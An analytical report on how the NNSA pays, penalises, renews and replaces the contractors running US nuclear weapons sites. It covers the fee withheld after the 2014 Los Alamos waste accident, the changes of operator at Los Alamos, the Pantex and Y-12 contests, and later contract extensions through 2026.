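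The $21.8 million that the operator lost through its ratings reflected other serious problems at the laboratory that year as well as the waste accident. The laboratory had stopped most work in its main plutonium building in June 2013 because of concerns about an accidental nuclear chain reaction, and many operations there had still not resumed. It had trouble with the cost and schedule of construction projects and failed a cybersecurity inspection. The agency also criticised ethical lapses by senior staff.

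The ratings left the operator with an award fee of $18.2 million. It was also due a fixed fee of $17.1 million, which did not depend on the ratings. Together, the fees for its NNSA work came to $35.3 million, about $17 million less than the year before. The NNSA then took the full amount under the safety clause.

### Fee that depends on safety

The Department of Energy's contracts for running facilities make the operator's fee conditional on safety and on the protection of classified information. If the operator breaks these terms, the contracting officer can reduce the fee without the operator's consent. This includes fixed fee, as well as award fee that the operator has already earned through good ratings. The current version of the clause, *970.5215-3 Conditional payment of fee, profit, and other incentives* (2024), divides failures into three degrees:

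| Degree | Reduction in fee otherwise earned | Examples of safety failures |
|---|---|---|
| First | 26–100% | A failure that causes or could cause death or serious injury; an accident that leads to a federal investigation board |
| Second | 11–26% | A breakdown of the safety management system; a failure that causes an exposure with only minor long-term effects on health |
| Third | Up to 11% | Repeated similar violations; failure to correct known problems or to notify the department |

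The contracting officer must also consider mitigating factors, including how much control the operator had over the event, what it had done to prevent it, whether it found and reported the problem itself, and its general safety record. The total reduction cannot exceed the fee for the period, so the government cannot use the clause to make the operator pay for damage above that amount.

The NNSA classed the burst drum as a first-degree failure. Under the version of the clause that applied to Los Alamos, an accident could qualify by causing more than $2.5 million in damage or cleanup costs. The burst drum easily met that test, although the radiation doses were small.

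The first-degree category gave the contracting officer wide discretion. Under the current bands, the smallest reduction for a first-degree failure would have cost the operator about $9.2 million of its $35.3 million in fees. The actual reduction was 100 percent, even though the laboratory had itself disclosed its violations of the waste rules. The NNSA acknowledged this disclosure in its evaluation but said the violations had made the accident worse.

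The fee tables in NNSA's *Management and Operating Contract for the Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), which the agency updated until 2018, confirm both stages of the calculation:

- The operator could receive $57.16 million for its NNSA work, made up of $17.15 million in fixed fee and $40.01 million in award fee.
- The fee determining official's ratings took away $21.85 million.
- The contracting officer took the remaining $35.31 million under the safety clause, in a letter of 18 December 2014.
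- The operator kept a separate fixed fee of $6.25 million for work that other customers, mainly other government agencies, had paid for.

These figures match the total in the Los Angeles Times' *Los Alamos lab contractor loses $57 million over nuclear waste accident* (2015), which reported that the company received $6.25 million of a possible $63.4 million. The $6.25 million was a fixed fee, not a reward for the work that the NNSA had rated Very Good. The safety clause also covered this fee, so the agency chose to leave the company money it could have tried to take.

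The laboratory's director, Charles McMillan, gave employees a different explanation. In a memo that Nuclear Watch New Mexico reproduced, he said that the score of zero for operations "accounted for the significant reduction in fee". That score cost the company about $8 million, while the safety clause cost it more than four times as much. Once the contracting officer had decided on a reduction of 100 percent, the company would have received the same $6.25 million even if it had been rated Excellent on every goal.

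The ratings still affected how long the company could keep the contract. To earn another year, it needed ratings of at least Very Good on four of the five goals and no rating of Satisfactory or below. It met neither condition, and the NNSA also cancelled an extra year it had already earned, which contributed to the company later losing the contract.

Nuclear Watch New Mexico and another watchdog group had asked the department to cut the award fee by at least half. The actual cut was much larger, and Nuclear Watch praised it as an "unmistakable message" to contractors. One problem with the decision was that the NNSA settled the size of the penalty before the investigation board had established how far the government's own offices shared the blame. When the NNSA wrote its evaluation in November 2014, it already had good evidence that the laboratory had broken the waste rules, but it only suspected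 that the laboratory's mistakes had caused the release or been a major contributor to it. The board did not publish its conclusions about the drum until the following April.

The Department of Energy treated the repository's operator, Nuclear Waste Partnership, more leniently than Los Alamos, although the board had found that the release above ground was preventable. In its *FY14 Fee Determination Scorecard*, the department rated the company Satisfactory on environment, safety and health and granted it half of the award fee for that category, about $256,000. That was the most the regulation allowed for a Satisfactory rating, whereas Los Alamos had received only 30 percent for each of its Satisfactory ratings.

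### Fines and the settlement with New Mexico

Before the Department of Energy imposes a civil penalty, it issues a notice describing the nuclear safety violations and their severity. The operator can contest the notice. This process is separate from the evaluation, and the government does not need to show that the operator performed badly over the whole year.

In 2016 the department cited Los Alamos National Security for violations connected with the accident. It did not impose a civil penalty, because it had already cut the company's fee. This avoided punishing the company twice for the same failure, but it also meant that, in practice, the most the company could lose to the federal government for that year was its fee.

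New Mexico had its own authority over the accident because it issues the hazardous-waste permits for both the laboratory and the repository. Its environment department proposed $54 million in fines. The NNSA had already warned in its 2014 evaluation that the federal government would very probably be responsible for significant fines and penalties. In a 2016 settlement, the Department of Energy agreed to fund about $74 million of projects in the state, including work on roads and water systems, instead of paying the fines.

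The fee cut therefore put pressure on the operator, while the settlement put pressure on the federal government. The NNSA could take money from the operator but had no reason to fine itself for weak supervision. New Mexico could make the federal government pay for failures at federally owned sites. An operator's fee would have been much too small to cover both the state's demands and the cost of reopening the repository.

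### The fee recovered, but ratings came to matter less

Los Alamos National Security's safety problems continued after 2014, though it did not have another year as bad. In fiscal 2015 the NNSA used the safety clause again and cut the company's fee by $7.7 million, or about 17 percent, leaving $38.0 million of a possible $55.7 million for its NNSA work. In fiscal 2016 the company received $54.8 million of a possible $61.3 million, or 89 percent, a slightly higher share than in the year before the accident.

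The fee figures alone don't show whether the recovery came from better performance after a severe penalty or from the government returning to its usual generosity once the accident was no longer part of the year under review.

The agency changed the contract so that, from October 2016, much less money depended on the ratings. Until then, 70 percent of the available fee for NNSA work had been award fee, tied to the ratings, and 30 percent had been fixed. The new terms cut the award fee to 20 percent, or $8.9 million in fiscal 2017. The worst possible rating could now cost the company less than half of what the ratings alone had cost it in 2014. The safety clause therefore mattered more, since the agency could still use it to cut the fixed fee after a serious accident.

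### Six Excellent sites in fiscal 2025

The NNSA's more recent ratings have been high. For fiscal 2025, it rated six of its eight sites Excellent and paid their operators about 91 to 92 percent of the available fee. It rated Los Alamos, which has had a different operator since 2018, Very Good and paid that operator 89 percent.

For every $10 million of available fee, an operator at 91 or 92 percent receives only $200,000 to $300,000 more than one at 89 percent. The six sites rated Excellent were at the very bottom of the range for that rating. An operator may care about the label for its reputation or its next contract, but an outsider cannot tell much about the relative safety of two sites from a gap of 2 or 3 percentage points.

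High ratings show that the government was broadly satisfied with the year's work and did not find a failure serious enough to outweigh it. A sudden fall in a site's ratings can also be a useful warning, especially if the written evaluation explains it. At Los Alamos in 2014, the ratings for individual goals showed that the weapons programme was doing well while operations were in serious trouble.

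An overall percentage can hide that kind of difference. The 2014 plan had five equally weighted goals, so an operator could receive nothing for operations and full marks for everything else and still earn 80 percent of its award fee, which is within the regulation's range for Very Good. Officials could lower the other ratings after a major accident, but to lower them before one, they would have to know about the danger.

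Workers at Los Alamos were already packing nitrate salts with organic litter in fiscal 2013, but officials did not know about it when they wrote that year's evaluation, and the drums had not yet caused any trouble. The operator earned 82 percent of its award fee for the year. Similarly, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico, the operator of Y-12 had rated its own security management "excellent" in the evaluation before the break-in there, and the NNSA had approved it.

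Figures on everyday accidents can also give a misleading impression of how well an operator controls rare but serious hazards. In the year of the burst drum, Los Alamos had no recordable injuries among its summer students and won the top status in a federal programme for workplace safety. McMillan told employees that injuries and the days lost to them were the lowest ever. This progress protected people from falls, cuts and other common injuries, but it had almost nothing to do with whether the laboratory understood the chemistry of its waste.

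Under the NNSA's 2014 plan, an operator that met the goals as written would generally be rated Good, and the two higher ratings were reserved for operators that did better. If officials applied the same standard in 2025, six of the eight sites must have done far better than the government asked. They may have, but easier goals or more lenient officials could produce the same ratings. To tell these explanations apart, an overseer would need to compare the ratings with evidence that the operator did not supply, such as independent inspections, and check whether known safety problems had reduced any operator's fee.

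## Re-tendering a laboratory: Los Alamos in 2006 and 2018

An operator with poor ratings can lose its contract as well as its fee. The Department of Energy has twice opened the contract for Los Alamos to other bidders, and a new company took over each time. The University of California, which had run the laboratory alone since 1943, was a partner in both companies.

| Operator | In charge | Owners | Length of contract | Yearly fee available |
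|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of California | 1943 to June 2006 | The university | No competition before 2005 | Less than $10 million |
| Los Alamos National Security | June 2006 to October 2018 | University of California, Bechtel, BWX Technologies, Washington Group International | 7 years, plus up to 13 earned through good ratings | About $60 million |
| Triad National Security | Since November 2018 | University of California, Battelle, Texas A&M University | 5 years, plus options for 5 more | Up to $50 million under the tender |

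### The shutdown of 2004

When the department extended the contract in 2001, it added terms on five areas that needed improvement. In 2003, it decided to open the contract to competition. According to GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008), the department had broad concerns about the laboratory's management that the university had not adequately addressed.

The best-known failures came after the decision to hold a competition. On 7 July 2004 staff reported two classified computer disks missing. A week later a laser partially blinded a student who was not wearing eye protection. Laboratory officials said that in both cases employees had ignored procedures and then tried to cover up what had happened. On 16 July the laboratory's director stopped almost all work. The number of reportable safety, security and environmental incidents had risen from 81 in fiscal 2002 to 98 in the year to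 June 2004, according to GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005).

Managers and NNSA staff sorted the laboratory's 384 activities by risk. Nearly all of the 341 low-risk activities resumed within about a month. Most of the 18 highest-risk activities restarted between October 2004 and February 2005, and the last restrictions ended in May. Staff identified more than 3,400 safety and security concerns and had to deal with 430 of them before work could resume.

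Investigators later found that the missing disks had never existed. Two employees had falsified an inventory sheet that listed them, according to AP's *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly*. The shutdown still had a purpose, since the 430 urgent concerns were separate from the missing disks.

The laboratory estimated the cost of the shutdown at $121 million, and the NNSA put the upper limit at $370 million, but GAO considered neither figure accurate. The laboratory had not recorded how much time its staff spent on the shutdown, so both sides had to estimate it. GAO gave the example of a unit with daily labour costs of $10,000, where low-risk work took up 40 percent of staff time. Once that work resumed, the laboratory would count $6,000 a day as a cost of the shutdown, while the NNSA would keep counting the full $10,000 until the unit's most hazardous work had also restarted. The NNSA also included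 far more of the laboratory's support costs.

The government paid nearly all of this, because the contract allowed the operator to stop work over serious safety concerns. Joe Barton, chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, objected that taxpayers should not have to pay for the university's failings, according to the committee's *Los Alamos Culture, Management Still a Concern, Witnesses Say*. The NNSA did propose to refuse $14.3 million, a small part of the total but more than the university's yearly fee. That amount included $8 million in staff costs for the first two days. The NNSA and the university were still negotiating over it in November 2005.

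### Bringing in industry

ExchangeMonitor reported in 2018 that the department had wanted a for-profit operator that would improve the laboratory's safety and management culture. To attract industrial companies, the department let bidders propose a maximum annual fee of $53.4 million to $79.7 million, at least five times what the university had received. The winner, Los Alamos National Security, combined the university with three engineering and nuclear firms.

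The contract also offered award term, extra years that the operator could earn through good ratings. GAO criticised the proposed terms before the department chose a winner. At Sandia, the operator needed a score of at least 90 percent, which counted as "outstanding", to earn an extra year. The Los Alamos tender required only 85 percent, although the NNSA's site manager thought the laboratory was ten years behind other sites in safety practices. GAO recommended requiring an outstanding rating everywhere, and the department broadly agreed. By fiscal 2012, however, Los Alamos National Security needed only 80 percent.

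The National Research Council, part of the National Academies, later examined how the new contracts had affected Los Alamos and Livermore, which changed operators soon after Los Alamos did. It found that the contracts had made both laboratories significantly more expensive to run and left less money for science. The fee was higher, and the new company at Los Alamos had to pay a New Mexico tax from which the university had been exempt. The government also had to contribute $30 million to the pension funds at each laboratory. Estimates of the total extra cost varied widely. For Livermore alone, the council's committee put it at $70 million a year and the laboratory's director at $130 million.

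Many scientists blamed the new contracts for the growing bureaucracy, in which staff needed approval even to buy office supplies. The committee disagreed, partly because it found many of the same problems at Sandia, where the operator had not changed since 1993. It thought the government's declining trust in all three laboratories was partly responsible. The committee also found that staff remained enthusiastic about their work. But it studied the quality of science and engineering, so its findings do not settle whether the new operator made Los Alamos safer.

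### How the operator ran out of years

An award-term contract rewards good performance with extra years instead of money. If the operator stops earning years, the contract ends when the existing term runs out. Los Alamos National Security started with seven years and could earn up to 13 more, which would have kept it in charge until 2026.

The NNSA later tightened the rules for earning another contract year by setting conditions for individual goals, so that good research could no longer make up for unsafe operations. After the 2014 radiation release, the company failed to earn a year and lost one it had already earned.

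The contractor then needed a rating better than Satisfactory on all six of its goals for fiscal 2015. It achieved this on five, two of which the NNSA rated Excellent. On the sixth, operations and infrastructure, it received 49 percent and needed 51 (Tabirian 2016, *Los Alamos Lab Tripped Up by Another Hazardous Year*). In May 2015 an electrical explosion at a substation had left a worker in critical condition with burns and head injuries. The laboratory had also lost certification of its system for tracking the cost and progress of large projects.

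The decision depended less on chance than the narrow margin suggests. Officials used their judgement to set the percentage, and they could see that operations had been the laboratory's weakest area for two years in a row.

Tabirian valued the lost years at $17 billion to $19 billion, but most of that was the laboratory's own budget. The owners lost only the fee, which would have been at most about $400 million over nine more years at the fiscal 2017 rate of about $45 million a year for NNSA work.

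### From notice to handover

The news that the contract would end in September 2017 came on 17 December 2015. A new operator did not take over until November 2018, almost three years later:

- The NNSA extended the contract by a year, to September 2018, while it finished choosing an operator for Sandia, according to Physics Today's *UC hangs on to the Los Alamos contract* (2018).
- In the summer of 2017 it published a draft tender with a maximum fee of $30 million a year. Companies objected, and the final version in October raised the limit to $50 million.
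- On 8 June 2018 it chose Triad from four valid proposals.
- It then extended the old contract again to allow a four-month transition, and Triad took charge on 1 November.

NNSA (2018) estimated that the new contract was worth $2.5 billion a year. The contract was for five years, with five one-year options. The government decides whether to use each option, whereas an operator earns award term by reaching a set score.

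Los Alamos National Security did not bid to keep the contract, but three of its four owners joined new bidding teams. The University of California joined Triad, Bechtel teamed up with Purdue University, and BWX Technologies joined the engineering company Jacobs. AECOM, which by then owned the fourth partner, stayed out. Three of the four known bids therefore included an owner of the company that the government was replacing. Few organisations have the experience to run a weapons laboratory, and bidding is expensive. The University of Texas approved about $4.5 million for its bid.

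In 2006 the government brought in industrial firms as part-owners of the company running the laboratory because it thought a university could not manage the site well enough. In 2018 it instead chose two public university systems and Battelle, a nonprofit that already helped run five national laboratories, and industrial companies such as Fluor returned to a supporting role.

The outgoing company employed most of the laboratory's roughly 12,000 workers, and the transition was designed to keep the workforce stable. The old plutonium facility also stayed in use. But after the 2014 accident, the department took a substantial part of the work, the cleanup of Cold War waste, out of the operator's contract. In April 2018 it gave the cleanup to N3B, a separate contractor partly owned by BWX Technologies.

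### Safety after the first change

In a 2008 review, GAO counted 57 security incidents involving classified information and 23 accidents serious enough for a formal investigation between October 2002 and June 2007. The university ran the laboratory until the last 13 months of that period, when Los Alamos National Security took over. Laboratory officials pointed out that security incidents had fallen since fiscal 2006, but GAO thought it was too soon to tell whether the decline would last.

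The officials also said the laboratory had cut its classified disks and similar items from 87,000 to 4,472 since June 2006. But GAO reported in 2005 that the laboratory, then still run by the university, had already gone from more than 80,000 such items to about 20,000 and planned to keep fewer than 5,000. Unless the two counts covered different things, the new operator mainly completed a reduction that the university had started.

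The new company made less progress on nuclear safety. Each nuclear facility must have an up-to-date analysis of its hazards and the controls on them. The company had promised to have these analyses in place at all but one of the laboratory's facilities by the end of fiscal 2007. In November 2007, only 2 of the 19 facilities complied. The laboratory had also suspended operations in the plutonium facility that September, because the shielding in a vault might not have been enough to prevent an accidental chain reaction.

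Similar problems continued there for years. In 2015 the department cited the company for breaking the rules meant to prevent such chain reactions (Bradley and Tabirian 2015, *DOE Issues Preliminary Notice of Violation to LANS*). By then the laboratory had also caused the 2014 release, which did far more damage than any accident GAO described from the university's last years in charge.

Fines are a poor way to compare the two operators. Los Alamos received four nuclear safety penalties worth nearly $2.5 million between fiscal 2003 and February 2007, but paid none because the university was legally exempt. The department also tends to act late. In October 2006, four months after the handover, police found classified documents and a memory stick in a subcontractor's home. The department fined the university, which had already left, $3 million and the new company $300,000. Seven weeks after that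 company, Los Alamos National Security, left in 2018, the NNSA cited it for a 2017 mishap that had nearly killed someone (Oswald, 2019, *LANL’s ex-operator cited for another safety violation*).

### Safety under Triad

Triad had its first serious accident within about two months. In December 2018 a load and its lifting hook came off a vehicle and badly injured a subcontractor's worker, according to NNSA's *Preliminary Notices of Violation* (2020).

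The plutonium facility had at least four safety incidents between February and July 2021. In one, workers put fissionable material in an unsafe place. In another, a torn glove contaminated three workers' skin with radioactive material, ExchangeMonitor (2023) reported. Workers handle plutonium through gloves fixed to the wall of a sealed box, so a tear can expose them. In January 2022, radioactive material escaped from one of these glovebox systems.

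The NNSA's *Preliminary Notice of Violation* (2023), issued in May, cited Triad for five violations over the 2021 incidents. A second *Preliminary Notice of Violation* (2023), issued that October, cited the company for five more over the 2022 release. The NNSA imposed no fine either time because it had already "substantially reduced" Triad's fee for the year in question.

All of these incidents had happened by December 2022, when the NNSA exercised all five options in Triad's contract at once, extending it to October 2028. NNSA (2022) cited price and past performance but gave the most weight to the need for continuity. Defense Daily reported that this was the third such extension for a weapons site that year. The agency gave up the chance to withhold a year after each bad evaluation, which is how it had eventually removed the previous operator.

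Triad's overall rating of Very Good for fiscal 2025 earned it about $25 million of a possible $28.5 million in award fee. It also received a Very Good, with 85 percent, for the goal that includes most safety programmes. NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025) found "no significant issues in performance" for that goal, although it describes a "high number" of incidents across the site, electric shocks, torn gloves, contamination, and repeated failures to follow operating procedures in the plutonium facility.

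Comparing these ratings with those from 2014 would be misleading because the agency has changed the weights. The nuclear weapons programme's share of the award fee rose from 20 percent to 35 percent. The 2025 plan also split most of the old operations and infrastructure goal between two goals worth 15 percent each, one of which covers construction.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), the independent federal reviewer, has inspectors at Los Alamos who report on it weekly. Their reports for 2026 describe a series of lapses in the plutonium facility:

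- In March, Triad paused all infrastructure work in the area after finding failures in work control and in the training of construction managers, according to DNFSB's *Los Alamos Activity Report for the Week Ending March 27, 2026* (2026).
- In April, a bag of waste from old equipment tore during a night shift and spread contamination along a corridor, as recorded in DNFSB's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Resident Inspectors Activity Report* (2026) for 24 April.
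- In May, workers sealed off a ventilation duct without telling the control room, although the change affected a barrier that keeps radioactive material inside the building. The laboratory declared a safety violation the next day, according to DNFSB's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Resident Inspectors Activity Report* (2026) for 15 May.
- In June, a fire broke out in a glovebox during a furnace test that used no nuclear material, according to Nuclear Newswire's *Fire in glovebox at LANL plutonium facility sparks safety discussion* (2026).

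There are also some signs of progress. Triad's own staff found the training problem that led to the pause in March. In February the NNSA's field office approved a new hazard analysis and set of controls for the plutonium facility, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Los Alamos gets plutonium safety basis approved by NNSA, DNFSB says* (2026). No incident under Triad has had consequences on the scale of the 2014 release, but accidents that severe are rare, so eight years without one is weak evidence that the risk has fallen.

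Safety problems persisted at the plutonium facility under all three operators. Twelve of the 19 incidents that raised concerns about chain reactions between 2003 and 2007 happened there, as did most of the incidents for which the NNSA has cited Triad. This suggests that much of the problem lies in the building, the work and the habits of the workforce, which each new operator inherited.

### More plutonium work

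The amount of dangerous work at Los Alamos has also changed, so incident counts alone cannot show which operator was safest. The laboratory spent about $2 billion in fiscal 2004. By late 2022, its annual budget was $4 billion and it had more than 15,000 employees, according to Texas A&M's *Feds Extend Management Contract For Los Alamos National Lab* (2022). Inflation explains some of the budget increase but not the extra staff.

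Much of the new work involves plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear warheads. In fiscal 2025 Triad delivered the first pit for the new W87-1 warhead nearly three months early and met its production goals for the year. It also restored a plutonium recycling process that the laboratory had lost in 2013. To fit in more work, the plutonium facility moved to round-the-clock operation four days a week in late fiscal 2024 and began expanding to seven days in April 2025.

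Triad is also removing old equipment and installing new machinery in the same building. The incidents of March, April and May 2026 all arose from this kind of work or from repairs, not from making pits. A laboratory that does more such work can have more incidents even if each job has become safer.

The reverse applies to parts of the previous operator's record. Fewer people handled plutonium during the long shutdown of the main plutonium building that began in 2013, so there were fewer opportunities for accidents. Triad no longer has to clean up the Cold War waste. A fair comparison would need the number of incidents per hour of similar work, which neither GAO's reviews nor the NNSA's evaluations provide.

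Some of the remaining danger also depends on funding that the operator does not control. In its *Review of the Los Alamos Plutonium Facility Documented Safety Analysis* (2025), the DNFSB asked for yearly briefings until the laboratory finishes a list of upgrades to the building's safety systems. In a passage quoted in Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *LANL Prioritizes Plutonium “Pit” Bomb Core Production Over Safety*, the board found that many of the projects were late, partly because of "inconsistent funding". It urged the department and the laboratory to consider giving these projects priority as the facility takes on more work.

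## Renewing or replacing an operator: Pantex, Y-12, Savannah River and Sandia, 2020 to 2026

The NNSA found it harder to replace the operator of the Pantex warhead plant and the Y-12 uranium plant than to replace the one at Los Alamos. In 2020 it decided not to keep the company that ran both plants. Pantex got a new operator four years later, but the old one still runs Y-12. The agency has since moved towards longer contracts, and in November 2026 it gave Sandia's operator up to ten more years without inviting other bids.

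### The award of 2021 and its cancellation

Consolidated Nuclear Security, led by the engineering firm Bechtel, had run Pantex and Y-12 under a single contract since 2014. The NNSA invited bids for a new contract on 9 November 2020. On 29 November 2021 it awarded the contract, worth up to $28 billion over up to 10 years, to Nuclear Production One, a team led by Fluor and Amentum. Two losing bidders, Bechtel and BWX Technologies, protested the award in December 2021, according to ENR's *DOE Cancels Disputed $28B Nuke Site Award to Fluor, Amentum*.

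In January 2022 the NNSA began reviewing its own competition, including alleged conflicts of interest. It cancelled the tender and the award on 16 May. NNSA (2022) said it wanted to protect the integrity of the process and that the plants' growing workload justified a separate contract for each. It did not say whether it had found a conflict of interest, so outsiders cannot tell how much the protests contributed to the decision.

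The split reversed a merger made eight years earlier. Until Consolidated Nuclear Security took over both plants, BWX Technologies, under an earlier name, had managed them under separate contracts.

### How a bid protest works

A bid protest asks an outside body to check whether an agency followed procurement law and the terms of its own tender. Losing bidders usually go to GAO, which decides protests as well as auditing agencies, although they can also go to the Court of Federal Claims. GAO does not decide which bidder would run a site best or most safely. A protest to GAO normally works as follows:

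1. The losing bidder files its protest. If it does so within 10 days of the award, or within 5 days of a required briefing on the agency's reasons, the winner generally cannot start work until the protest is over. The agency can override this pause in urgent cases.
2. The agency defends its decision and hands over the relevant records. GAO has 100 days from the filing to rule.
3. If GAO upholds the protest, it recommends a remedy, such as evaluating the bids again. Agencies almost always comply, though they don't have to.
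4. The agency can instead take "corrective action" and reconsider the award itself. GAO then usually dismisses the protest, and its 100-day limit no longer applies.

The NNSA chose corrective action in January 2022 and spent about four months on its review. It then began a new tender, which took another two years.

A weapons plant has to keep operating during a bid protest, so the agency usually extends the existing contract and the incumbent keeps earning its fee. If one of the incumbent's owners lost the new competition, that owner can therefore benefit from protesting even if GAO eventually rejects the protest. Bechtel was in this position in 2021. That does not mean its complaint was unfounded, and the NNSA investigated the allegations.

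A protest by the company now called BWX Technologies delayed Y-12's change of operator after the 2012 break-in. Consolidated Nuclear Security, which had won the 2012 competition, could not start work at Y-12 or Pantex until 2014, Exchange Monitor reported.

A competition can also go smoothly. When a Honeywell subsidiary beat three other bidders for Sandia in December 2016, nobody filed a protest, according to Defense Daily's *No Protests Filed Against Sandia Lab Contract Award*. The previous operator, Lockheed Martin, left at the end of April 2017 after a four-month transition.

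### A new operator at Pantex, the old one at Y-12

After cancelling the award, the NNSA extended Consolidated Nuclear Security's contract at both plants for at least two years, with an option for a third, saying it needed the time to plan separate competitions. It published the final tender for Pantex in July 2023, with bids due by 14 September, according to GovCon Wire's *NNSA Seeks Proposals for Management, Operation of Pantex Plant* (2023).

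On 13 June 2024 it awarded the contract to PanTeXas Deterrence, more than three and a half years after the first tender. PanTeXas's four owners include companies from several sides of the earlier dispute. Fluor had led the team that lost its award, BWX Technologies had protested against that award, and the security company SOC was a partner in the outgoing operator. The fourth owner is the Texas A&M University System, also a partner at Los Alamos.

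The company that the NNSA decided to replace in 2020 still operates Y-12. Its contract now runs to 30 September 2027, with no options left to extend it, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (2026). If the company stays until then, it will have run Y-12 for almost seven years after the agency first invited bids for a successor contract.

### Savannah River: a competition with a deadline

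The NNSA opened a competition for the contract to run Savannah River, its tritium site, on 27 February 2026. Bidders submitted proposals in May. On 10 August the agency used the last option in the contract with the incumbent, Savannah River Nuclear Solutions, to extend it to 30 September 2027. NNSA (2026) valued the extension at $2.3 billion and said the extension would keep the workforce stable while officials evaluated the bids.

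SRNS, owned by Fluor and Newport News Nuclear, won the contract to run the Savannah River Site in January 2008. In 2022 the government extended the contract by up to five years, for as much as $12 billion (Bennet, 2026, *NNSA Extends Savannah River Site Contract with SRNS Through 2027*). SRNS will therefore have held the site for more than 19 years after winning a single competition.

The extension leaves limited time to resolve a bid protest. If the handover takes four months, as it did at Los Alamos and Sandia, the new operator must begin preparing by about the end of May 2027. If GAO also needs its full 100 days to decide a protest, the NNSA would have to choose a winner by about mid-February. If it chose later, a protest could force the agency to extend the incumbent's contract again without competition.

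### Ten more years at Sandia

On 23 November 2026 the NNSA posted a justification for extending the contract of Sandia's operator, Honeywell's National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia, without seeking other offers. The company can now operate Sandia until April 2037. Defense Daily reported that the extension could be worth about $63.55 billion.

As at Los Alamos, only a small part of that sum would be fee. Contract documents from the Department of Energy (2022) show that the company could earn a fee of $26.9 million in fiscal 2019 and received $25.7 million. The available fee was about 1 percent of the contract's annual value, which officials had put at $2.6 billion in 2016. Only $7.7 million of the available fee was award fee.

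Federal law normally requires agencies to let all qualified companies compete for a contract. An agency that wants an exception must explain in writing which one applies and why. For Sandia, the NNSA may have used the same exception as it did when it extended the Lawrence Livermore contract two years earlier. NNSA's *Justification for Other than Full and Open Competition LLNL MO Contract Extension* (2024) cited section 3304(a)(3) of title 41 of the United States Code, which allows an agency to choose a particular supplier to keep it available for a national emergency, or to maintain essential research at certain institutions. Those institutions include federally funded research and development centres, and both laboratories are such centres.

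The NNSA also justified the Livermore extension by describing the operator as uniquely qualified. It expected a change of operator to increase costs and risks, and saw no prospect that a competition would meaningfully improve performance or cost. That last prediction is hard to check without inviting bids. The extension was worth about $26.2 billion and ran for five years from September 2026, with an option for a sixth year and up to six months more.

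The government had previously extended Sandia's contract without competition, but for a more limited purpose. In 2011, it said it needed to extend Lockheed Martin's contract while it prepared a competition, and it planned to use an exception for work that only one responsible supplier can do (Department of Energy, 2011). It did not choose a winner until December 2016 and extended Lockheed's contract several times in the meantime. The 2026 extension could postpone the next competition by a decade.

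| Site | Operator's owners | Operator won its contract in | Latest end date under current terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pantex | BWX Technologies, Fluor, SOC, Texas A&M University System | 2024 | October 2044 |
| Y-12 | Bechtel, Leidos, ATK Launch Systems, SOC | Competition of 2012 | September 2027 |
| Savannah River | Fluor, Newport News Nuclear | 2008 | September 2027 |
| Sandia | Honeywell | 2016 | April 2037 |

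The NNSA's workload may have made the Sandia extension more attractive. Without it, contracts for four of the agency's eight sites (Sandia, Y-12, Savannah River and the Nevada site) would have run out between April and November 2027. The agency has blamed limited procurement capacity for some earlier delays in holding competitions, and its federal workforce has shrunk since then.

### The 2022 case for longer contracts

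The NNSA had already concluded that it was reopening its contracts too often. In January 2022 its administrator, Jill Hruby, set up a team called the Enhanced Mission Delivery Initiative to find out what was slowing the weapons programme. The team conducted about 250 interviews, mostly with current and former NNSA officials and operators' representatives. It published 18 recommendations that September in *Evolving the Nuclear Security Enterprise*.

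The team found that a competition absorbs the attention of an operator's leaders for about two years, one before the competition and one during the handover. That is a fifth of a ten-year contract and a tenth of a twenty-year one. The team also considered one- or two-year extensions disruptive. Hruby later called one-year terms "incredibly destabilizing" because sites could not keep their leaders, according to Defense Daily's *DoE Nuclear Weapons Agency Moving Away From One-Year Options*.

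The team recommended that every contract should last five years, with further extensions of five years at a time. It also wanted the NNSA to:

- stop using award fees, which it thought did not motivate most of the workforce
- let operators make more decisions without prior federal approval
- treat some requests as approved if headquarters missed a deadline
- reward operators and federal staff for taking and managing risks, while balancing the needs of the mission against safety and security.

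The agency adopted only part of this programme. It kept award fees because federal rules would have made the total fee smaller if it were fixed, and officials thought a smaller fee would be a poor incentive. It did lengthen contracts. In April 2022, before the team had published its report, the NNSA exercised all five one-year options at Sandia at once, and it did the same at Los Alamos that December. The new Pantex contract has a five-year base period and three possible five-year extensions. Officials told GAO they would assess it as a model for other sites.

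The NNSA's leaders may not have settled on a contracting model yet. In January 2026 Scott Pappano, the agency's second-in-command, said he was "absolutely considering contracting differently", although he also praised the existing management contracts (Defense Daily, *NNSA Should Approach Contracting Differently, Pappano Says*).

### What GAO found in 2025

GAO reviewed the initiative in February 2025. The NNSA had turned the recommendations into 15 reforms and counted 11 as "implemented". It used that term when the responsible team had stopped taking significant action, whether or not the original problem had gone away. In some cases, the agency had dropped the original proposal and done something else.

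GAO examined six reforms and found that most of the teams behind them relied mainly on interviews. Senior officials acknowledged that they had not gathered much quantitative data. The reliance on interviews weakens the case for longer contracts, because many of the interviewees worked for operators, which have an interest in keeping their contracts. Their evidence still has some value, since they know best how much work a handover involves. A stronger test would compare costs, staff turnover and accidents before and after changes of operator.

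Officials at two bodies responsible for independent checks, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board and the Energy Department's Office of Enterprise Assessments, told GAO that the teams had not contacted them while developing the reforms. They worried about how a greater willingness to accept risk would affect their areas of responsibility. Several current and former federal managers feared that some of the reforms would make it harder to oversee contractors.

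GAO used Y-12's Uranium Processing Facility to show why this mattered. The project is expected to cost about $4 billion more than planned and finish six years late. In a March 2024 analysis, the NNSA identified poor contractor performance as a root cause. The federal project office at Y-12 found that the contractor's professional judgement had carried more weight than that of federal project managers, which helped explain why the problems had not come to light sooner. The failure concerned cost and schedule, but an agency that defers too readily to its operator can also miss safety problems.

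GAO made eight recommendations, including that the NNSA set clear goals for its reforms and monitor whether the reforms increased the risk of waste or abuse. The NNSA agreed to all eight.

### Competition or continuity

Looking for a new operator can be expensive and disruptive. In the Pantex and Y-12 competition, bidders spent money pursuing a contract that the NNSA awarded and then cancelled, and the agency had to run the Pantex competition again. Managers at both plants spent years not knowing who would employ them. After the cancellation, Consolidated Nuclear Security welcomed its extension as "much-needed stability". The company had an interest in saying so, but frequent changes in senior management can also interrupt safety improvements that take several years.

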